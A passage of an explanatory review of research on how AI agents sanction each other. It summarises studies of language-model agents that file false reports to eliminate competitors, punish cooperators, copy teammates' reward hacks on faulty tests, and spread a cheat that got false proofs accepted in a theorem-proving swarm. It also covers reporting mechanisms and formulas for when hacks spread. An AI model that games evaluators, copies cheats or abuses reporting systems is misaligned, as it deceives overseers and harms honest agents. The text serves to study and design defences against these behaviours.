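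In one game, a door opens only while one of two agents holds a lever. The agent at the lever loses 1 and the agent at the door gains 1.1, so any payment between 1 and 1.1 leaves neither worse off than if both had done nothing. After one agent learned to hold the lever, the other stopped paying, and the first kept holding it at a loss.

The payments come out of the payer's own reward, so learning favours the smallest payment that keeps the other agent working. If the other agent's policy has settled and no longer reacts, that payment is zero. Chelărescu measures exploitation as how much better an agent would have done by learning independently. Independent learners in this game stay put and score 0, so an unpaid agent at the lever is exploited by about 1 point per game.

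Chelărescu then gave the agents an action for refusing payments. This stopped the exploitation but also the cooperation, and both agents stayed put. A fair payment had to fall within a range only 0.1 wide, which may be why the agents didn't find one.

In the larger game of Cleanup, one agent has to clean a river before apples grow for the other to collect. The collector paid the cleaner and did worse here, falling to −60 while the cleaner reached 100. Agents that learned without payments scored about 5 each. When the collector tried to pay less, the cleaner stopped working. Together the pair earned 40, compared with 10 for independent learners, so a designer who checked only the group's total would not have noticed the exploitation.

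### False reports against competitors

A report differs from a beam or a payment because it makes a claim that somebody can check. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Yaowen Ye and Jacob Steinhardt tested whether language models would abuse a reporting system in three simulated environments, each lasting up to 15 rounds:

- Marketing: 16 to 64 agents advertise products on a social-media platform. In each round, 64 simulated users vote for at most one post each, and an agent's reward is its number of votes. The norms forbid deceptive claims and discriminatory advertising, among other things.
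- Chatbots: 16 to 64 agents compete in pairs to answer the same request. Five simulated users vote, and the winner earns 1. The norms forbid harmful content and misinformation.
- Fishery: 4 to 20 agents share a lake with room for 3,000 fish, and each can take up to 100 a round.

Half of the agents in each run were good and half were bad. The researchers finetuned some bad agents on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code, and matching good agents on good advice and secure code. None of these examples concerned advertising, fishing or reports, but such training can make a model misbehave in unrelated tasks, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The researchers prompted other bad agents to win at all costs. Two further versions of this prompt added either a hint that the agents could get competitors removed or an explicit instruction to use reports to do so.

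Any agent could report another for breaking the norms. In the simplest mechanism, any report immediately removed its target, which then earned nothing for the rest of the run.

In marketing and chatbots, the finetuned bad agents filed a much larger share of false reports than the good ones. Some openly stated their motive, including one that reported a seller of a similar product because "it's always good to eliminate competition". As a result, compliant agents were removed almost as fast as violators, so the threat of removal was a weak deterrent.

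In the fishery, most of the finetuned bad agents' reports were accurate, and the mechanism removed violators faster than it removed compliant agents. Ye and Steinhardt attribute the difference from marketing to what agents gain from a removal. In marketing, removing any competitor frees votes, whether or not it followed the rules. The average rises from 4 votes each with 16 agents to about 4.3 with 15. In the fishery, the lake can regrow at most 225 fish a round, or about 11 for each of 20 agents, so removing an agent that takes 100 saves about nine times as many fish as removing one that takes its share.

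This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Removing a compliant fisher also leaves more fish for the others, and an agent gives up nothing by filing a report, so one that cared only about its catch would report everyone. The agents prompted to win at all costs came close to this, filing so many false reports that most of the agents were gone within three rounds.

Visibility may explain some of the finetuned agents' accuracy. In the fishery, every agent sees what the others caught in the previous round. A marketing agent sees only the 4 to 16 most popular posts, and a chatbot sees only its opponent's answer. But poor visibility can't explain why bad agents filed more false reports than good ones in the same environment.

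A careless report is also more likely to be accurate when there are more violators. In a sample of transcripts, the judge model flagged 31% of marketing agents, 56% of chatbots and 55% of fishers. A report against a random agent would be right about as often in the fishery as among chatbots, and much more often than in marketing.

Some of the "false" reports may have been true. The researchers counted a report as false if their judge model had not flagged its target. A more expensive judge found violations by 28% of the chatbots and 13% of the marketing agents that the first judge had cleared.

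The chatbot prompts may also have encouraged abuse. A single sentence instructed every agent to consider its leaderboard standing and whether its last opponent had broken a norm worth reporting. Good agents were given the same sentence, however, so it can't explain the whole difference.

The main pattern reappeared when Ye and Steinhardt used GPT-OSS-120B instead of Qwen3-Next-80B. More training on bad data also led to more false reports in marketing, for example, as training went from 10,000 to 20,000 examples. The number of competitors made no clear difference. A few bad agents used the system in other ways, such as threatening to report a rival or asking others to report a third agent.

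### Five ways of acting on a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared the simple mechanism with four others:

- Naive: every report removes its target.
- Checked: a small language model examines the target's recent actions, and the target is out only if the model finds a clear violation.
- Backfire: works like Checked, but a rejected report removes the agent that filed it.
- RepVote: each agent has a reputation based on how many of its past reports the checking model confirmed. Reports by agents with a low reputation count for less, and the model examines a target only when the reports against it carry enough weight.
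- EscRepVote: works like RepVote, but false reports reduce an agent's reputation by more than accurate ones raise it, and each further false report reduces it by more than the last.

The researchers tracked the shares of violators and compliant agents that each mechanism had removed over the rounds. They compared the result with random removal, which scores 1. If the ratio of the two shares stays constant, that ratio is the mechanism's score. In that case, a score of 3 means that the mechanism removes violators at three times the rate of compliant agents.

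| Environment | Bad agents | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Finetuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Marketing | Told to win | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Marketing | Abuse hinted at | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| Marketing | Told to abuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbots | Finetuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
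| Chatbots | Told to win | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbots | Abuse hinted at | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbots | Told to abuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishery | Finetuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Fishery | Told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| Fishery | Abuse hinted at | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishery | Told to abuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

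The naive mechanism did worse than random removal in five of the twelve settings. Checking the reports improved the score in every setting but one, where it made no difference, even though the model that checked them was tiny by current standards (0.6 billion parameters).

Backfire had the highest score in five settings, all with bad agents whose prompts hinted at or demanded abuse. Those agents file so many false reports that they are easy to identify. But Backfire scored 0.72 against finetuned chatbots, the lowest result in the table, because it removes honest agents when they or the checking model make a mistake. If an honest agent files one report a round and the model wrongly rejects one in ten, the agent has a 79% chance of being removed within 15 rounds.

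EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings, and its lowest score was 1.77. It punishes a false report by giving the agent's later reports less weight, never by removing the agent. Ye and Steinhardt recommend it to designers who don't know what kind of bad agent to expect.

That ranking is uncertain. With chatbots told to win, EscRepVote took second place by 3.93 to 3.87, and its score changed by more than that gap when some settings were repeated with four random seeds instead of eight. Against finetuned marketing agents, for example, it scored 2.76 originally and 3.40 in the repeat. Backfire also has the higher average over the twelve settings, at 3.0 against 2.8, so the case for EscRepVote rests on its worst results being better than Backfire's.

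The score also measures how well a mechanism chooses its targets, not how many violators it removes. If the proportion stays constant, removing 10% of violators and 1% of compliant agents scores 10, while removing 90% and 30% scores 3. EscRepVote removes violators more slowly in some settings, and a designer who needs them removed quickly might accept a lower score.

### How reputation falls with false reports

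Let v be the number of an agent's reports that the checking model confirmed and f the number it rejected. The agent's reputation is

ρ = (α + v) / (α + β + v + φ)

where φ is the penalty for rejected reports. Ye and Steinhardt set α = 2 and β = 1, so a new agent starts at 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's reputation to a suspicion score for the target, and the model examines the target when the score reaches 2/3. A single report by a new agent is therefore enough.

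RepVote uses φ = f, so an accurate report and a false one have equal weight. An asymmetric version uses φ = kf, with k = 3. EscRepVote counts the first false report k times, the second 2k times, and so on, which gives φ = k·f(f + 1)/2. For an agent with 10 accurate reports and 20 false ones, the formulas give:

| Update | φ | Reputation | Reports by this agent that trigger a check |
|---|---|---|---|
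| Symmetric | 20 | 12/33 ≈ 0.36 | 2 |
| Asymmetric | 60 | 12/73 ≈ 0.16 | 5 |
| Escalating | 630 | 12/643 ≈ 0.02 | 36 |

An agent can report the same target only once a round, so under escalating updates this agent could not trigger a check on its own in a 15-round run.

Escalation also prevents an agent from using accurate reports to make up for false ones. Suppose an agent files 300 reports, starting with the accurate ones, and wants to keep its reputation at 2/3 or above. It can include 100 false reports under symmetric updates, 42 under asymmetric updates and 9 under escalating updates. Ye and Steinhardt proved that under escalating updates, any constant share of false reports eventually drives an agent's reputation to zero.

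But this also applies to honest agents that make mistakes. If the checking model rejects one in ten of an honest agent's reports, its reputation falls to about 0.60 after 30 reports and 0.16 after 300. With symmetric updates, it would be about 0.90 after 300 reports. Fifteen rounds are too few for this to matter much, but a platform that runs for months would probably have to let old mistakes expire. An agent could reset its reputation to 2/3 by returning under a new name, but no new agents joined these simulations.

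### What training against the mechanism might change

Removal was only a stated penalty in these simulations, and each agent was good or bad from the start. The study therefore shows which agents a mechanism removes, but not whether the threat of removal reduces violations or false reports.

A trained agent's incentives would depend heavily on the mechanism. In marketing with 16 agents that each average 4 votes, a successful false report raises the accuser's average by about 0.27 votes a round. Under Naive and Checked, the accuser loses nothing if the report fails, so training would favour accusing everyone. The apple collectors learned to use their beam for a similar advantage without any reward for firing it. Under Backfire, the accuser loses all 4 of its votes if the report fails, so accusing is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 94% (4/4.27).

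The same threshold applies to an honest agent that reports a real violation, since it gains no more from the removal than a liar would. Backfire could therefore teach agents not to report at all. EscRepVote avoids this, but it deters false reports only if agents value their influence over later reports.

A trained agent might also learn to deceive the checking model, which reads the accuser's stated reason along with the target's actions. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that a sophisticated adversary could attack the model directly and that they did not test this.

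Their labels may make the fastest mechanisms look worse than they were. An agent counts as a violator if it breaks a norm at any point in the run. If a false report removes an agent in round 2, the agent has had little time to break a norm, so it is more likely to count as compliant even if it would have broken one later.

### Punishing the most generous

Some language models punish cooperators without any obvious advantage to themselves, unlike the bad agents in marketing, which stood to gain from removing competitors. In the working draft *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes in a public goods game. Four players each receive 20 tokens a round for ten rounds, and every token put in the common pot returns 0.4 tokens to each of them. After seeing the contributions, a player can give each of the others up to 10 punishment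 points. Each point takes 3 tokens from the target and 1 from the punisher. The targets don't learn who punished them.

A player who punishes a generous contributor gains nothing directly, and loses future income if that contributor then gives less. Teo measured how much the punishment players received changed with each additional token they contributed. A positive number means the models punished high contributors more.

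| Model size (parameters) | All rounds | Round 1 only | Change in final contribution when players could punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.07 | 0.13 | −0.25 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.62 | 1.41 | −2.20 |
| 3 billion | −0.01 | 0.01 | −2.32 |
| 7 billion | 0.54 | −0.54 | −1.97 |
| 14 billion | 0.41 | 1.04 | −2.18 |
| 32 billion | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.51 |

Three of the six models punished high contributors more than low contributors, and the largest model did the reverse. Contributions in the last round were slightly lower at every model size when punishment was available, whereas in comparable human experiments they rose by about 12 tokens. Punishing high contributors doesn't seem to explain the drop, because contributions fell most in the 3-billion-parameter model, which punished high and low contributors about equally.

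Retaliation doesn't explain the pattern either, because how much punishment a model received in one round was almost unrelated to how much it gave in the next. Teo suggests that the models pick out the most conspicuous contributor from the start. That fits the 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter models, but the 7-billion-parameter model punished low contributors more in round 1, even though it punished high contributors more overall.

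These results are fragile. Teo also tested the names "deductions", "fees" and "points" for the sanction, keeping its effect the same. The tendency to punish high contributors changed substantially with the wording, and Teo treats it as a secondary finding that needs replication. Teo concludes that the fall in contributions comes from the sanction's economic effect and not its name, but the 14-billion-parameter model's final contribution still ranged from 5.9 tokens with "points" to 10.7 with "punishment". Either the wording matters in ways that are hard to predict or the results are very noisy.

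People punish cooperators too. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports public goods experiments with 16 groups of participants around the world. In some places people punished only low contributors, while in others they punished high contributors just as much. According to *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment*, many students in Muscat, Istanbul, Minsk and Athens paid to punish people more generous than themselves, while students in Boston, Melbourne, Chengdu and Zurich quickly took the chance to benefit from investing together.

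In some groups, punishment of cooperators cancelled the benefit of allowing punishment. Such punishment was more common in countries with a weak rule of law and weak norms of civic cooperation. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that the option to punish helps only groups that already have strong norms of cooperation.

People who punish cooperators may be taking revenge on those who punished them earlier, but the models did not retaliate in this way, so findings about human groups may be a poor guide to which models will misuse a power to punish. Model size is not a much better guide, judging by the six Qwen models. A designer can instead run a trial, record what each target did before it was punished, and check whether violators receive more punishment than compliant agents. The trial should use several wordings of the rule, since a model that punishes violators under one wording may punish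 cooperators under another.

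## Whether punished violations still spread through a team

Even when the right agent is sanctioned, other agents may copy its violation. Teams that cooperate usually share their work, so when everyone can see a sanction, the other agents learn that the act is forbidden and may also learn how to do it.

Suppose a fishing agent can gain 5 tons by filing a false catch report, but would need time worth 4 tons to work out how to get one accepted. Its net gain is 1 ton, so an expected penalty of 2 tons deters it. If the managers then publish a neighbour's false report and its punishment, the agent can copy the method and gain the full 5 tons. Publishing the case deters this agent only if it also raises the expected penalty from 2 tons to more than 5. Publication can encourage false reports even more in a trial-and-error learner that has never filed one, because the published case can supply its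 first example.

When everyone already knows how to break a rule, news of a punished violation should act only as a warning. Vinitsky and colleagues showed that trained agents can learn from public sanctions what their group disapproves of. Okamoto and colleagues found a similar effect in language models that had only read about a sanction. Their prompts mentioned the regulation and a small fine. When they added that another company had been fined, compliance rose from 8% to 92% in Grok 4.1 Fast and from 12% to 80% in Gemini 3 Flash, although the small fine alone had lowered compliance in several models. The models learned nothing from this news about how to break the rule, since anyone can order the cheapest toner. News that another agent had escaped an audit lowered compliance, though the fall was statistically significant in only two models.

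A sanction can also reveal that violations are common. Diekmann, Przepiorka and Rauhut (2015), in *Lifting the veil of ignorance*, paid 466 people according to the number they reported after throwing a die, with no punishment for lying. People who learned that others had lied were more likely to lie themselves. The paper traces the idea to the sociologist Heinrich Popitz, who argued in 1968 that norms are stable partly because people underestimate how often others break them. In another laboratory game, Galbiati, Schlag and Weele (2013), in *Sanctions that signal*, compared sanctions imposed by the experimenter with sanctions chosen by a participant who knew how much effort the others had made. Cooperative participants took the chosen sanctions as a bad sign about the group, which made the sanctions much less effective.

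### Rejected cheats in a shared record

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tests whether language-model agents copy a teammate's cheat after the system has rejected it. The preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents and six frontier models. The first 14 experiments used only GPT-5.6 Luna, which accounts for about 80% of the agents, so most of the rates below describe that model.

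Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer. The instructions told agents not to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent therefore failed the faulty test or reported it. Passing that test almost always meant breaking the rule, so Vaid could measure violations independently of what the system accepted.

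Agents in teams could also open a record of their teammates' submissions, usually with a label of "accepted" or "rejected". The rates below come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little:

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| An empty team record and the rule for acceptance | 33% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, in the experiment on reversals | 96% |
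| The same cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed its acceptance and penalised the cheater | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected | 34% |

The difference between 7% and 33% came from one sentence, not from having teammates. That sentence told agents that a submission was labelled accepted when its code passed the visible tests. This described the detector, and many agents then satisfied the detector instead of the norm.

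Seeing an accepted cheat raised the rate much further, to 94%. Most agents also copied a cheat that the record labelled as rejected. One likely reason is that an agent could run the visible tests itself, see that the cheat passed, and conclude from the stated rule that the system would accept its own copy despite the label.

It is unclear whether seeing a rejected cheat made agents more likely to cheat in the experiment with the AI reviewer. The reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, and 34% of the agents that then saw a rejected one cheated. Vaid takes this as evidence that rejection offers only partial protection. The 34% rate is far above the 7% of agents that cheated alone, but almost the same as the 33% that cheated with an empty record when they knew the rule for acceptance. The listed conditions of the reviewer experiment don't include an empty record, so we can't tell which comparison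 is right.

The note about the audit came closest to a visible punishment. It cut copying from 96% to 68%, but twice as many agents still cheated as when the record was empty. The note combined two messages, so agents may have copied less because the cheater was penalised or because the cheat no longer counted as accepted.

In all of these experiments, rejection was a label in a file that didn't reduce the reward of the agent that cheated or the agents that copied it. Vaid also didn't train any agent on the outcome, so these results apply only to stated penalties.

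Timing mattered for warnings too. An honest agent's message in the team chat reduced copying when the cheat had no label, but largely failed once the system had accepted the cheat.

Vaid also tested whether agents kept cheating on a new problem with an empty record. In the same conversation, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. With 168 agents in each condition, that smaller gap could easily be chance. Carry-over seems to depend mainly on the agent seeing the earlier conversation, so clearing its context between tasks may prevent most of it.

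The largest experiment placed one cheater in networks of 256 agents, some of which were grids where each agent had six neighbours. Submissions had no labels. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If 44% of the first cheater's six neighbours copied it, there would be about 2.6 new cheaters. This estimate is probably too high, because the 44% includes agents with several cheating neighbours.

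### Hacks that spread from trained agents

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, started with agents that had learned to cheat from a reward, whereas Vaid's cheaters had no special training. They trained four open-weight models on programming tasks for 500 steps, rewarding them for passing an evaluator with known weaknesses. A stricter evaluator, which did not affect the reward, checked whether the programs worked.

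All four models learned to pass the weak evaluator without solving the tasks. When their prompts described the evaluator's weaknesses, instructions not to exploit them delayed and reduced the hacking but didn't stop it. In another version, the models instead learned about the testing environment from synthetic documents before the reward training. Two of these models, based on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Gemma-3-12B, were the sources for the experiments on spread.

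The agents that received the sources' work had not learned to hack, and their parameters stayed fixed. In the simplest test, each saw 3, 5 or 10 of a source's passing programs for other tasks, then wrote its own program. In the shared-memory test, it could consult a growing record of both agents' work over 12 rounds. The table gives the percentage of programs that were confirmed hacks:

| Receiving model | 3 programs from Qwen source | 10 programs from Qwen source | 10 programs from Gemma source | Memory shared with Qwen source |
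|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5 | 84.9 | 18.6 | 28.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1 | 76.5 | 14.7 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.8 | 76.7 | 19.1 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2 | 40.9 | 15.6 | 16.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1 | 17.4 | 12.1 | 11.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 11.0 | 16.4 | 1.4 | 5.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The other six models copied hacks from programs in about 1% of cases or fewer. Some may have been unable to reproduce the hack, but that is unlikely for GPT-5.5, a strong programmer. The Qwen source's hack spread more than the Gemma source's, probably because it looked like ordinary reusable testing code, while the Gemma source's hack looked out of place.

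A model that doesn't copy hacks from another agent's programs may still adopt them from its plans. When the Qwen source wrote plans instead of programs, Llama 3.3 70B produced hacks for 16% of problems on its first attempt, although it had copied none from the source's programs. Claude Opus 5 showed the opposite pattern, producing hacks for only 0.2% of problems when given plans. No model produced hacks on its first attempt when the plans came from an agent without the hacking training.

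Repeated failure also weakened resistance to hacking. In one setup, GPT-5.5 saw the Qwen source's programs, and the evaluator returned an error and let it try again when an attempt failed. GPT-5.5 then adopted a hack in 15% to 25% of the episodes that had begun with a failed attempt. Rejecting an honest but failed attempt can therefore encourage an agent to hack when it can see a hack that works.

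### When a hack grows or dies out

Hu and colleagues also ran chains of six agents in which each agent saw only the previous agent's passing programs. They derived a condition under which a small share of hacks grows.

Let x be the share of hacks among the passing programs. If each agent sees k of them and x is small, the chance that it sees a hack is about kx. Let θ be the probability that an agent produces a hack after seeing exactly one, and u the probability that it passes the evaluator when it has seen none. Each attempt then produces a hack with a probability of about kθx, and some other passing program with a probability of about u. The share of hacks in the next agent's passing programs is therefore about Rx, where

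R = kθ/u

Hacks become more common if R is above 1 and rarer if it is below 1. For example, with k = 5 and θ = 10%, R is 0.625 if agents pass 80% of tasks without hacking, so a 4% share of hacks falls to about 2.5% at the next agent. If agents pass only 20% of tasks without hacking, R is 2.5 and the share rises to about 10%. With the same willingness to copy, hacks can become rarer on easy tasks but more common on hard ones, because fewer honest programs pass the hard tasks and hacks make up more of those that pass.

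The formula assumes that agents never hack without an example and that their responses stay the same along the chain. An R below 1 guarantees decline only if a small share of agents hack at the start, so a large initial outbreak could still grow.

The chains for Gemini 3.1 Pro support the condition. On tasks that the model passed at most half the time when working alone, R was about 3.4 (95% interval 1.4 to 6.3) for hacks with comments justifying them, but below 1 for hacks without them. Along the chains, the justifications became more frequent and more persuasive, and the share of hacks rose sharply. On the full set of tasks, R was below 1 and hacking declined.

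Hu and colleagues then added correct programs to the pool from which each agent's examples came. Their estimates implied that R would drop below 1 once the added programs made up about 53% of the pool. Hacks kept growing without added programs, persisted at 36%, and declined at 53% and 69%. Each level had only three chains, but the shift to decline occurred at about the predicted share.

By this measure, Vaid's tasks were unusually favourable to spread, because no correct program could pass the faulty test and u was close to zero. The comparison is loose, since Vaid's record also showed failed programs. The 94% rate may therefore be higher than the rate in teams that can usually succeed honestly.

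Hacking can also bring an agent more work. Some orchestrators, agents that assign tasks to others, chose the hacking agent more often than they chose a clean version of the same model, because the hacking agent had a better record of passing. If the team shares its programs, the other agents then have more hacks to copy.

### A hundred agents proving theorems

Agents in these experiments mostly chose between copying a cheat and ignoring it. A Google DeepMind case study that appeared on 3 September 2026 gave its agents more ways to respond. The Indian Express identifies the study as *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. According to Kumari (2026), in *Can AI agents police each other?*, 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematical problems. They had a public message board, private messages and a library of accepted proofs. Their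 instructions prohibited cheating, and a program checked each proof.

The agents had correctly solved 37 problems when one of them discovered a way to get false proofs accepted. The method spread through the library and private messages in about 27 minutes, and cheating agents claimed the remaining 34 problems. Kumari gives these figures for the agents' behaviour:

- About 9% exploited the weakness.
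- Another 5% followed the rules at first and cheated later.
- About 24% became whistleblowers.
- About 62% remained unaware of it.

Of the roughly 38 agents that knew about the cheat, about 14 used it and 24 objected. They copied it at a much lower rate than Vaid's agents did, though the model, the task and the agents' available choices all differed. The lower rate still didn't save the remaining problems. Each one closed as soon as the system accepted a proof, so a few agents that cheated quickly could close them all.

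The objectors used the same channels that had spread the cheat. They checked suspicious proofs, warned others, filed complaints and proposed better checks. Some argued that cheaters should lose their credit and that the affected problems should reopen. But the objectors couldn't remove a false proof, reopen a problem or penalise anyone, and nobody monitored the complaints in real time. One objector stopped working until somebody restored the integrity of the system, and another left. When agents compete for problems, such protests leave more problems for the cheaters to claim.

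According to The Indian Express, the researchers concluded that such groups need graduated sanctions and rules that members choose collectively. The study shows that agents can object without being told to, but it didn't test whether sanctions would have worked. It is also a single case, so the shares of cheats and objectors could be quite different in another run.

### Changing the record, the reward or both

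A sanction that changes only the reward can work even if everyone knows how to cheat, provided that copying the cheat no longer increases an agent's reward. The detector must then catch the copies as well as the original. This may be difficult, since the model in the regulatory simulations sometimes reworded an old loophole to get past the patch against it. The reward must also change for the right agents. In the theorem-proving case, cancelling the cheats' credit and reopening the 34 problems would have returned those problems to honest agents, but fines alone would not have.

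Removing cheats from the record limits copying, but not cheating that agents come up with themselves. At the 33% rate Vaid found with an empty record, about five agents in a team of 16 would cheat in the first round with no example to copy. The formula for R leaves out this independent cheating. Removing the cheating agent, as in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, stops it from earning later rewards but doesn't by itself delete the work that others can copy.

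A verifier that checks work before the team sees it can change both. Hu and colleagues showed that such a check multiplies R by the verifier's acceptance rate for hacks divided by its acceptance rate for other passing programs. If R is 3.4 and the verifier accepts 90% of other passing programs, it must accept fewer than about 26% of hacks for hacks to decline. Lowering both acceptance rates by the same proportion doesn't help, because only their ratio matters. In their tests with planners and programmers, every verifier reduced the number of hacks that reached the final output, but even the best ones rejected some correct programs. Most verifiers also accepted more hacks when they could see that the program had passed the weak evaluator.

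The calculation assumes that rejected work is no longer visible, but Vaid's teams could still see rejected cheats. Vaid proposes accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and suggests future research on removing rejected cheats from the record.

Hiding rejected work from everyone could make cheats harder to detect, though. In the theorem-proving case, one objector discovered the cheat by reading accepted proofs in the shared library. A designer could instead tell the whole team that a violation was penalized, but show the method only to agents that check the work. This approach is promising because the purchasing assistants complied more after news of a fine that revealed no method. A researcher could test it by training teams under the same penalty, leaving the punished work visible to only some teams, and comparing how often the cheat reappears.
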